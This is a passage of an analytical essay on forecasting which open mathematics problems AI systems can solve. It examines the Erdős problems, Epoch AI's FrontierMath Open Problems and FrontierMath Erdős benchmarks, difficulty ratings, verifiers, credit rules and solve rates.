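Here C is a constant, and the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero because log log n keeps growing, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs. In 1984, mathematicians proved that the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(4/3), and nobody had improved that exponent since.

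On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This gain is small, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed δ above zero.

This problem would have counted as hard under Tao's cue. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told OpenAI that "every mathematician working in Combinatorial Geometry thought about this problem". It is not the only exception to the cue, since Adamczewski and Bloom name two other famous problems that AI systems have solved, 146 and 183.

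One reason all this effort was a poor guide to the problem's difficulty is that much of it was aimed at proving a false conjecture. Most mathematicians who worked on the problem assumed that the conjecture was true and tried to prove it, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem*. They had some reason to, because other researchers had shown that it holds for most ways of measuring distance other than the usual one. But every attempt to prove a false conjecture will fail, so 80 years of such failures are little evidence of how hard it is to find a counterexample.

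Problem 1196 suggests a similar lesson. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, and it was neither obscure nor famous. According to commenters cited in Nature, everyone who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. GPT solved it in its original form.

Suppose each new approach to a problem has a one-in-five chance of working. Ten teams trying ten independent approaches will all fail only 11% of the time, while ten teams trying the same approach will all fail 80% of the time. Ten failures are therefore strong evidence of difficulty if the approaches were independent, but weak evidence if the teams shared one approach. A forecaster who measures prior scrutiny by counting papers or person-years cannot tell these cases apart, though one who reads the papers may be able to.

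The unit distance result disproves the rule that AI solves only neglected problems, but AI could still be more likely to solve a neglected problem than a famous one. OpenAI says it ran the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but doesn't say how many, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the model succeeded on famous ones.

Most of the open problems may be obscure, so the obscurity of most solved ones doesn't show that AI does better on obscure problems. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom estimates that by August 2026 AI had solved three to five problems of the same calibre as the 68 open ones he picked for their difficulty and interest. If those 68 were all that remained at that level, AI had solved roughly 4% to 7% of such problems. The 60 or so new contributions by AI alone, nearly all on the roughly 640 other problems, suggest a rate of about 9%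 for the rest.

By this estimate, the less prominent problems were only slightly easier. The difference would be smaller if some of the 60 contributions are only partial solutions. But it could be larger for equal effort, because famous problems probably received more attempts, and from stronger unreleased models. By October 29, people or AI systems had also solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026).

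Tao has also noticed that the more independently an AI system works, the simpler its solution tends to be. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he thinks this is partly a selection effect. Researchers can run an autonomous system on hundreds of problems at once, so they use it on the long tail, where simple solutions are common. On harder problems, people tend to work alongside the model.

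### Does the field matter?

Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics or graph theory (the study of networks). Quanta Magazine reports that these fields have proved more accessible to language models than others, and that this is the main reason the Erdős problems became a testing ground for AI. A problem's field would be a convenient predictor because forecasters always know it.

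Tsoukalas and colleagues' successes were also concentrated in combinatorics, number theory and one branch of optimization. They suggest this is because Lean's library of existing mathematics is well developed in these areas, and because problems there often break down into smaller steps that a system can handle one at a time. Gaps in the library would make a problem harder for a system that must write in Lean, but not for one that writes ordinary prose, so a field's effect on difficulty may depend on the form of the answer.

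The Erdős problems are a poor test of this because few of them come from other fields. Counts of AI successes across mathematics are also a poor test, because if AI users mostly try combinatorics problems, most of their successes will be in combinatorics, whichever field is easiest. Jin and colleagues found that their records of open problems overlapped heavily with the Erdős collection, and they treat the records as evidence of which kinds of claim people make.

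Comparing solve rates would avoid this, and Tsoukalas and colleagues report a few for the same system.

| Source of the problems | Solved | Tried | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | 9 | 353 | 2.5% |
| Conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences | 44 | 492 | 8.9% |
| Open questions in algebraic geometry | 2 | 4 | 50% |

Algebraic geometry has the highest rate, though it is not a field that people describe as easy for AI. With four problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, and the researchers chose these problems individually. They solved two, one of which had been a well-known open question for about 15 years. The other two rows cover broadly similar mathematics, yet their rates differ by a factor of more than three. Field alone would not have predicted this difference, and how people collect a set of problems can evidently matter a great deal.

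A problem's solution may also come from a different field. The unit distance problem belongs to discrete geometry, but the counterexample came from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers. Specialists in that field knew the tools well, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem. A forecaster could reasonably expect models to do well on problems that need a standard tool from a distant field, since their training data covers both fields widely, but it is usually hard to identify such problems without knowing the solution.

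### Telling a model that a problem is open

Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved. They learned to word their requests to make problems seem easier than they were. If they are right, difficulty for AI depends partly on the prompt, and a sweep that labels each problem as unsolved will underestimate what the model can do. The early runs on the AES cipher, which ended with the response that such a well-studied cipher had no easy flaws, would fit this explanation.

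But this was the experience of two users, not a controlled experiment. They may also have improved their prompts in other ways or moved on to easier problems. Newer models may behave differently. Hiding a problem's status may not work for famous conjectures, which a model is likely to recognise from its training data.

A proper test would give a model the same problems with and without telling it that they are open. Success on the Erdős problems as a whole was rare in early 2026, and reliably distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 attempts with each prompt, more than three times the number of open problems on the site. On problems that a model solves about half the time, around 90 attempts with each prompt would be enough to detect a drop to 30%. The best choice would be problems solved after the model's training data ends, because the model could not have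 read the answers.

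## Mathematicians' advance ratings in FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from Epoch AI, has separate estimates of a problem's difficulty and importance. Before anyone had solved the problems, the mathematicians who contributed them estimated how significant a solution would be, how many people had tried to find one and how long it would take. A forecaster can compare these estimates with the problems AI systems later solved. Erdős's prizes are poor ratings of difficulty because they also reflect how important he thought a problem was.

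Epoch AI introduced a pilot of *FrontierMath: Open Problems* with 14 problems on January 27, 2026. Contributors suggested problems from their own research that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, then rated each one. Their estimates of how many people had made a serious attempt ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. Their guesses of how long the mathematician best placed to solve the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Epoch AI wanted problems with at least an 80% chance of being solvable as stated, though contributors were often very unsure how likely that was.

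Using the ratings to forecast AI results assumes that problems that look hard to mathematicians are also hard for AI, because nobody asked the contributors how likely an AI system was to succeed. Epoch AI also did not pick problems for being hard for AI.

### Checking an answer nobody knows

Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions a verifier can check. In one problem, the solver must find a polynomial with a particular property. A computer can quickly test any polynomial, but nobody knew how to find a suitable one. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. For these, the solver submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers for which no construction is known. Passing is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

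Verifiers save mathematicians from reading many wrong proofs, but they limit which problems can be included. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. The benchmark therefore favours questions that ask for a concrete object or algorithm, many of them in combinatorics and number theory.

In January, Epoch AI gave the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models could generally solve warm-up versions with known answers, but showed little promise on the open problems. Sometimes they recognised a problem as open and gave up, much as Barreto and Price had noticed with the Erdős problems. By July, Epoch AI was running leading new models four times on each problem, with web search and up to a million tokens of output per run.

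### Notability is not difficulty

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts the problems into four tiers by how notable a solution would be.

| Tier | Definition |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Someone posed it at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It connects to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme. |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work solved problems like this, but few people outside the subfield would take much interest. |
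| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn at least the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. |

These definitions mostly describe how many mathematicians would care about a solution, not how hard it would be to find. The two are probably somewhat correlated, because important problems tend to attract more attempts, and people will already have solved the easy ones. But a problem can be extremely hard even if few mathematicians care about it, and some important problems can have short solutions.

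The tiers classify notability, which is easy to confuse with difficulty. For example, Dan Romik, one of three mathematicians on the editorial board, refers in a commentary for Epoch AI to problems with "the highest difficulty classification".

### Guessing how long a solution would take

The time estimates are the closest thing in the survey to a difficulty rating. According to Epoch AI, the mathematicians generally warned that these guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise", but Epoch thinks that such a wide range must carry some information. The range runs from one week to ten years, a factor of about 500, so someone whose guesses were typically wrong by a factor of five could still tell the quickest problems from the slowest, but could not reliably separate neighbouring categories, such as 1–3 months and 3–12 months.

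Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who is also on the editorial board, doubts that time is a good way to think about difficulty. In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that the best students solve an International Mathematical Olympiad problem in about an hour and a half, while a professional mathematician might well take longer. Contest problems need only a limited set of techniques, but there is no limit to what one might have to try in research. Litt also described a research problem he first tried in 2016 and solved in 2024. One ingredient of the solution did not exist until 2023, so even the right expert working full time might have made little progress before then.

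Litt suggests that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the proof afterwards, but warns that once a model has found a proof, people can decide the problem was never hard. This method also can't help forecasters, who need to judge difficulty before a proof exists.

In the same interview, Litt gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, about a 15% chance of being proved within ten years. He said mathematicians had some sense of what a proof should look like, whereas they had almost no ideas for the Hodge conjecture or the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models solved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, less than ten months after the interview. The other two conjectures were still open in late November. Litt had the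 order right, though a random guess would pick the right one of the three a third of the time. The proof came much sooner than he expected.

### The hypergraph problem

The first AI solution that Epoch AI counted was to a problem about hypergraphs from Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. A hypergraph is a set of points together with a collection of groups of those points. The problem asks for hypergraphs with as many points as possible that meet two conditions. Every point must belong to at least one group, and for any selection of groups, at most a given number n of points may lie in exactly one of the selected groups. For n = 20, the best known example had 64 points, and mathematicians had proved that none could have more than 71. The full task was to find a general method that improved on a published lower bound by a constant factor.

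According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian rated the problem moderately interesting and estimated that 5–10 mathematicians had seriously tried it. He guessed that an expert would need 1–3 months, and gave a 95–99% chance that the problem was solvable as stated. In a longer write-up for Epoch AI, he reported a consensus that better bounds would need "some kind of conceptual breakthrough". But he said the lower bound's proof felt coarse and inefficient, so that bound might be easier to improve than the upper one.

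In March 2026, Barreto and Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro that removed an inefficiency in the earlier construction. Brian had wondered whether this approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. His remark about inefficiency was a useful clue, but the talk of a conceptual breakthrough may have made the problem sound harder than it was.

Epoch AI then ran other models on the problem, four times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each succeeded in two runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in one. Three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, never solved it. That makes five successes in 12 runs for the first three models and none in 12 for the others. A rating of 1–3 months stays the same from one model to the next, so it cannot predict when AI systems will start to succeed unless a forecaster also knows how capable they are. (METR's curve, stretched far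 beyond the tasks it was fitted to, would have given Opus 4.6 a chance of roughly 4% to 10% per run.)

### Problems short of attention

The 2-adic numbers are a number system in which two numbers are close together if a high power of 2 divides their difference. Their absolute Galois group describes the symmetries among the solutions of polynomial equations with 2-adic coefficients. The benchmark problem was to find a presentation of this group, a list of generators and the rules they obey. Mathematicians already had presentations of the corresponding groups for odd primes.

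In Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2*, David Roe, who contributed the problem, predicted that the answer was "likely to be messy". He expected the solution to need no major new concepts and hoped this would make the problem a good target for AI. The last major work on presentations of such groups dated from the 1980s, and one mathematician said the problem had mainly lacked attention.

Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q2* records that Roe got an answer from Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and that the verifier accepted it. GPT-5.5 Pro produced another answer two weeks later. The verifier's checks did not amount to a proof, but Roe and David Turturean then worked one out with AI help. Roe's written comment predicted the outcome better than the problem's tier could have. The problem is rated a "solid result" because of its value to number theorists, which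 has little to do with whether the answer is messy or deep.

In his January interview, Litt named another problem that mainly lacked attention. A polynomial's Galois group describes the symmetries among its roots, and mathematicians want to know whether every finite group is the Galois group of some polynomial with rational coefficients. As Huang, Jackson and colleagues explain in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, researchers had shown this by 1989 for all 26 sporadic groups, which are exceptional groups outside the main families, except the Mathieu group M23.

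Epoch AI's own staff contributed the M23 problem, which Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* rated a major advance, with 5–10 serious attempts, 3–12 months of expert work and a 95–99% chance of being solvable. Others made it sound harder. *Third SAIR competition*, which announced a contest on related groups, called it notorious and likely to be quite difficult. Jackson (2026), in *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q*, says it had resisted every attempt for nearly four decades. Litt also thought it was probably hard, but was sure it would be solved if the US government spent a substantial part of its $200 million annual mathematics budget on it.

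Huang and colleagues solved the problem in August 2026 with help from AI. This supports Litt's view, but he also said that because of specialisation, "basically all problems" get too little attention. If so, lack of attention does not help a forecaster tell which problems will be easier for AI.

The ratings give a forecaster little further help. The hypergraph problem and M23 had the same estimates for serious attempts and for the chance of being solvable. The one with the shorter time estimate was solved first, but two problems in neighbouring categories are too little evidence to judge the estimates.

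### Broken records

Some problems require finding an object that beats an existing record or fills a known gap. In February 2026, for example, Epoch AI added the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows to the benchmark. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Apart from the two smallest grids, the number of rows must be a multiple of four, and 668 was the smallest multiple with no known example.

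*New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that in August Alpöge announced Hadamard matrices of order 668 and of every other order up to 2,000 for which none had been known. Alpöge called the work "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude. Since all these orders were solved together, the result suggests that 668 was famous because it was the smallest unsolved order, not because it was much harder than the larger ones.

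Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* concerns a type of cubic equation whose rank measures how rich its rational solutions are. The record rank of 29, set in 2024, was the first improvement in 18 years. On August 20, 2026, a leaderboard listed a curve of rank at least 30, credited to Claude with Alpöge and Ava Howell, and three days later one of rank at least 31. Epoch AI had hoped that any AI solution would come from a useful new idea.

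At least one record could be beaten with almost no new mathematics. Epoch AI's *A Genus 2 Curve over the Rationals with a Rational Torsion Point* asked for a curve with such a point whose order is a prime of at least 31, when the record was 29. In a test the day before Epoch AI released the expanded benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol searched the web and found a suitable curve in a public database. Anyone who had checked that curve for this property would have recognised it as a solution. Epoch AI raised the target to 37.

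### Impossible tasks and faulty verifiers

Epoch AI estimates that at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of the problems are unsolvable as stated. In some cases the required object may not exist, and in others it may be too large for the verifier to check. If 15 of 50 problems were unsolvable and AI had solved 10, the solve rate would be 20% overall but 29% among the solvable problems.

Impossible problems may also distort comparisons between tiers. Epoch AI excluded problems that most mathematicians believe have no solution, but kept some on which opinion is unsettled, especially if they were significant. One of these amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a major open question in topology. If impossible problems are more common in the higher tiers, those tiers will have lower solve rates even if their solvable problems are no harder.

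One problem, *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, turned out to be impossible after Epoch AI included it. The task was to find an election in which each voter approves a set of candidates and every possible committee is unfair. A committee is unfair if a large enough group of voters could claim their share of the seats and all do better. Becker, Greger and Peters proved that no such election exists, and credit GPT-6 Astra with the main idea and the proof. Epoch AI counts the problem as solved, although the verifier could never have accepted an answer. The prompt also misdirected models by instructing them to find a counterexample.

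A verifier that rejects correct answers can make a problem look harder than it is, and one that tests for something weaker than the real question can make it look easier by accepting answers that do not settle it. Litt warns that some of the verifiers may turn out to have the second fault. On July 31, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. One was about surfaces with many singular points. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by letting its string pass through itself once. Epoch AI had used this problem in January as its example of a breakthrough.

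### Results by tier

Epoch AI expanded the benchmark to 50 problems in July. The table below covers 11 problems from the pilot and the expanded version. Epoch AI's newer problem pages don't include the survey answers, so only two problems have figures for attempts and expert time. A dash marks a missing rating.

| Tier | Problem | Serious attempts | Expert time | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
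| Moderately interesting | Hypergraphs | 5–10 | 1–3 months | Solved by AI, March 2026; removed in July |
| Moderately interesting | Torsion point of prime order 31 or more | — | — | Found by AI in a database, July 2026 |
| Moderately interesting | Elliptic curve of rank 30 | — | — | Solved by people and AI, August 2026 |
| Moderately interesting | Curve with more than 642 rational points | — | — | Unsolved in August 2026 |
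| Moderately interesting | Littlewood polynomials | — | — | Unsolved in August 2026 |
| Solid result | 2-adic Galois group | — | — | Solved by AI; first accepted answer in June 2026 |
| Solid result | Surfaces with many singular points | — | — | Removed in July 2026 (verifier) |
| Major advance | Mathieu group M23 | 5–10 | 3–12 months | Solved in August 2026; first credited to people |
| Major advance | Committee elections | — | — | Solved by people and AI; no such election exists |
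| Breakthrough | Knots | — | — | Removed in July 2026 (verifier) |
| — | Hadamard matrix of order 668 | — | — | Solved in August 2026; provisionally credited to AI |

The tiers do not rank problems by difficulty. People and AI together have solved two problems rated as major advances, while two problems in the lowest tier remain unsolved. Epoch AI's *Many Rational Points on a Genus-2 Curve* requires beating a record from 2008. Its *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure* requires infinitely many polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1 and whose normalized Mahler measure is at least 0.97, compared with a record of 0.954.

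The ratings may still help to predict what AI can do with little human help. Among the solved problems with a known tier, those that Epoch AI credits to AI alone are all rated as moderately interesting or solid results. But the table cannot be used to calculate a solve rate for each tier, because it leaves out most of the benchmark and solved problems are easier to learn about than unsolved ones.

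Thomas Bloom, the third member of the editorial board, expected solutions to come in batches, as each new model brought certain kinds of problem within reach, with long quiet periods in between. The solutions for M23, the Hadamard matrix and the elliptic curve did all appear in August, but Alpöge worked on two of them, so the cluster may reflect one researcher's interests as much as a new model.

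### Who gets the credit

Until September 16, 2026, Epoch AI credited a solution to AI only if the AI had found it completely on its own, and otherwise to people. Under that rule, it marked M23 as solved by humans, because one of the mathematicians had said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. A day later, it provisionally credited the Hadamard matrix to AI, though the announcement named three people as well as Claude.

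In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI had not solved by itself. It changed the status of several problems and suggested counting "human + AI" solutions as AI solutions in analyses that must classify each solution as either human or AI.

Whether joint work counts makes a large difference in such a small sample. Of the seven solved problems in the table, Epoch AI credited four to AI alone, one of them provisionally. Counting joint work would add the elliptic curve and the committee elections, and probably M23. If difficulty means the chance that AI fails under stated conditions, it is more useful to count only the problems AI solved alone, because expert guidance changes the conditions. For example, Peters doubts that the team would have found the committee proof without Astra, but also says that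 Astra does not seem able to solve the problem from a simple prompt.

### Revising the ratings in hindsight

Epoch AI recorded the ratings before seeing the results, and described the benchmark as essentially a preregistration of how interesting the problems are. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* noted that Brian planned to publish the hypergraph solution, in line with his advance rating. Four months later, Epoch AI removed the problem, judging in hindsight that it had not been notable enough.

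The removal may reflect a stricter standard as well as second thoughts prompted by the solution. The problem came from a 2019 paper, so it would not qualify as moderately interesting under the definition Epoch AI published in July, which requires such problems to be at least ten years old. In March, Epoch AI had removed another problem, which had an AI-generated solution, after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right.

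Bloom warns that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and realised it only when someone found a simple proof, and that this could happen with some of the problems in this benchmark. Revising a rating is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much a result matters, but it spoils a test of the original forecast. Suppose AI solves four of the ten problems in a tier, a solve rate of 40%. If the organisers then drop two of the four because their solutions looked too easy, the rate falls to 25% (two of eight), although the AI has solved the same problems. Dropping them would also make the original ratings look more accurate than they were.

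Epoch AI tries to limit such revisions by choosing the lowest tier that seems plausible. But it says that whether a problem needs a new idea will become clear only when mathematicians study the solutions.

Epoch AI also hopes that the benchmark will provide a "denominator" for AI's successes, which the public record on the Erdős problems mostly lacks. The list of problems does provide one, since it includes unsolved ones. In June, however, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on the website, so visitors can no longer see which models have failed on an unsolved problem or whether every leading model has tried it.

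## Sixty-eight Erdős problems chosen for their difficulty

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on September 1, 2026, comes closer to a controlled test of how well an expert can predict difficulty. One mathematician chose the problems before anyone had solved them, every model tried all of them under the same conditions, and Epoch AI published the failures along with the successes.

Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős website, picked the 68 problems in August 2026 from the 652 then open. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he once wrote that he hoped modern mathematics could clear away the more obscure Erdős problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". His selection is an attempt to identify such a core in advance.

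### One mathematician's choice

Bloom looked for the open problems that seemed most difficult and most interesting. A problem qualified only if a human proof or disproof would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He set no target number of problems and no upper limit on difficulty, so the list could include problems that look hopeless. Where Erdős had left several versions of a question, Bloom took the one closest to its spirit, usually the hardest.

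The selection therefore mixes difficulty with importance, as Erdős's prizes did. A very hard problem that few people care about would not have made the list. Bloom's list includes many problems with large prizes, but it also includes many with none and leaves out some open problems with large ones. In principle, someone could use these differences between the list and the prizes to test whether Bloom or Erdős judged difficulty better.

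Adamczewski and Bloom call their choice of problems very personal and subjective, and admit that it is heavily biased towards topics that both Erdős and Bloom liked. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. (The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 do not form a Sidon set, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3.) A single new insight could settle all seven, although Adamczewski and Bloom would be surprised if one did.

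Bloom tried to avoid problems whose solution would immediately settle another on the list. The exception is a question about how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each, so a proof of one would refute the other two. The 68 conjectures come from 65 numbered problems and give a forecaster somewhat less evidence than 68 unrelated problems would.

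### The official run

Each conjecture is written as a statement in Lean, and a model has to prove either the statement or its negation. Contributors to a public library had already written 50 of the statements. Epoch AI used an AI system to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. A checking program accepts an answer only if it proves exactly the original statement and adds no assumptions. The models had no internet access, but they could run algebra software and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

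Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, disproving problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proving problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics questions with known answers. A forecaster who relied on that score would have been far too optimistic about Bloom's list.

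A pricing mistake turned the official run into an accidental test of a larger budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the model at roughly half its true cost. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran on to between $545 and $572. With the extra money, Astra also disproved problem 1, for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left this success out of the score. Nearly doubling the budget thus raised the number of solutions from two to three. (The software also told Astra that it had more money left than it did, and the model might have worked differently had it known the true figure.)

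### What repeated attempts add

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and changes to the software around the model. These runs did not follow the benchmark's rules, but they show how much the five solved problems differ. The table counts all attempts, including the official ones.

| Problem | Attempts | Solved for $100 or less | Solved for $300 or less | Solved at any cost | Range of costs |
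|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | $47–$271 |
| 126 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | $154–$249 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | $405–$1,384 |
| 548 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $617 |

Bloom put all five problems on the same list, but on this evidence Astra could solve two almost every time for $300 and the other three rarely or never at that price. The official score of two was therefore not luck. If chance had played a large part, a second run would probably have solved a different pair.

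Results on the unsolved problems were just as consistent. Astra tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and solved none. On the five solved problems, it succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. Coding agents' repeated attempts at a task also mostly end the same way.

Astra may still have been able to solve a few of the 56, since it would fail all three attempts on about 30% of the problems it has a one-in-three chance of solving. The extra runs found two problems that Astra solved one time in three, so there may be about one more like them among the failures. The runs are much weaker evidence about problems with a lower chance of success. If Astra had a 5% chance of solving a problem, it would fail all three attempts 86% of the time.

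All these attempts cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, so about 98% of the money went on attempts that failed. Knowing beforehand which five problems would be solved would have saved almost all of it, which suggests how valuable a good predictor of difficulty would be.

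### The five solutions

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest open question he left. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before 2026, the best construction had brought it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, while the best proof showed only that it could not fall below a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough. Its argument uses linear algebra to build the sets from a sequence of matrices, and doesn't show how large n has to be. The model's two disproofs were essentially the same.

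Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. A network is bipartite if two colours are enough. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi considered infinite networks that are nearly bipartite, meaning that any n points can be made bipartite by deleting a few links. The number of deletions may grow with n, but only very slowly. They suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the growth is slow enough.

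For problem 126, one takes n whole numbers, adds every pair, and counts the primes that divide at least one of the sums. In 1934, Erdős and Pál Turán proved that this count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked several times for any improvement. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000.

Problems 74 and 126 were the only two that Astra solved every time, and both have several solutions. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the model's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The arguments for both problems are elementary. A problem with many short solutions should be easier for a solver that tries one idea after another, but nobody could have counted the solutions before finding them.

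Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is a warning against judging difficulty by the length of a proof. It concerns trees, which are connected networks without closed loops, and states that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points. A well-known collection of Erdős problems called it "one of the most tantalizing" in its field. Astra's proof is surprisingly short. Let m be the number of links. For every possible ordering of the points, count the points that share a link with the first one. The total over all orderings is

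2m × (n − 1)!

If the network lacks some tree with k points, then by induction this total is at most (k − 2) × n!. Dividing both sides by 2 × (n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so any network with more links than that must contain the tree.

Problem 571 concerns how many links a network of n nodes can have before it must contain a given smaller network. Erdős and Miklós Simonovits asked whether, for every fraction α of at least 1 and less than 2, there is a smaller bipartite network for which this number grows like n^α. Astra proved that there is. Bloom considers this the most difficult of the five solutions, and mathematicians have not yet worked out how it relates to the large body of earlier work.

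Astra solved problems 548 and 571 equally often, once in three attempts, although one proof fits in a paragraph and the other may take experts a long time to understand. A difficulty rating based on the finished proofs would have been very different for the two problems.

Three of the five solved problems concern networks, compared with roughly a quarter of the whole list. With only five solutions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

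### The cost of writing a proof in Lean

To succeed on this benchmark, a model has to find a proof and write it in Lean, and writing it in Lean can be harder than finding it. The clearest example is the unit distance problem, which was not on Bloom's list because an OpenAI model had already solved it. Epoch AI reports that the proof took 18 pages in prose and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The proof relies on a deep theorem that the prose version could cite, but Lean's library did not contain it, so the Lean version had to prove it from scratch.

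Under Epoch AI's rules, a model that found an 18-page proof like this one would very probably have run out of money before finishing, and its attempt would have counted as a failure. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate what models can do in mathematics. Grading the informal arguments in the 66 failed official attempts would show how often a model found a proof but still failed, but it would require the human judgment that Lean was meant to replace.

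Other results also suggest that writing in Lean is a separate obstacle. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only 42% of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof.

This obstacle is hard to forecast because its size depends on the solution. A forecaster can check beforehand how well Lean's library covers a problem's own field, but the proof may draw on another field, as the unit distance counterexample did.

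The format also affects which solutions Astra finds. Elementary arguments take the least work to write in Lean because they need little from the library. Astra's two most reliable successes were both elementary, but this doesn't show that the model can solve a hard problem only when an elementary argument exists.

Counterexamples may have a similar advantage. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks the public database of Erdős problems, which in October 2026 recorded a Lean version for 70% of the disproved conjectures and 54% of the proved ones. The gap could have other causes, such as disproofs being more recent on average.

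Some difficult problems get no credit for progress of a kind mathematicians value. If someone shows that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, many mathematicians would regard that as close to the last word on it for now. The benchmark counts it as a failure. For a forecaster, however, a known link of this kind is useful and available in advance, because proving the conjecture must then be at least as hard as proving the famous one. (Refuting it could still be easy.)

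### Seventeen solved by the end of October

Epoch AI reported that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026, a quarter of the list in about two months. Its page still showed that count on November 23, but nobody had updated it since October, so the true number may be higher.

The 17 include Astra's five, and many of the rest come from OpenAI's October release. The rise from 3% to 25% does not measure how much AI improved, because some of it comes from dropping the benchmark's cost limit and Lean requirement, and the later count also includes any solutions that people found without AI.

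Published counts do not allow a fair comparison with the roughly 590 open problems that Bloom passed over in the same period. Willems shows 5 problems changing to resolved in the database in August and 14 in September. The database recorded only one change between September 9 and October 17, so it missed the October solutions. Even if all 19 changes were to problems Bloom passed over, they would amount to about 3% of those problems. Astra alone had solved 7% of the ones he chose by September 1. The most likely reason for the difference is that Epoch AI had just spent more than $220,000 on Bloom's 68, not that they were easier.

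It is therefore hard to say whether Bloom's selection predicted anything. Four of the five models failed on every problem, as one would expect if he had picked hard ones, but they might have done nearly as badly on any 68 open Erdős problems. AlphaProof Nexus proved 2.5% of the Erdős statements it tried, which were not selected for difficulty. A model with that success rate would fail on all 68 about 18% of the time. Four models scoring zero is stronger evidence than one, though not four times as strong, because models tend to fail on the same problems.

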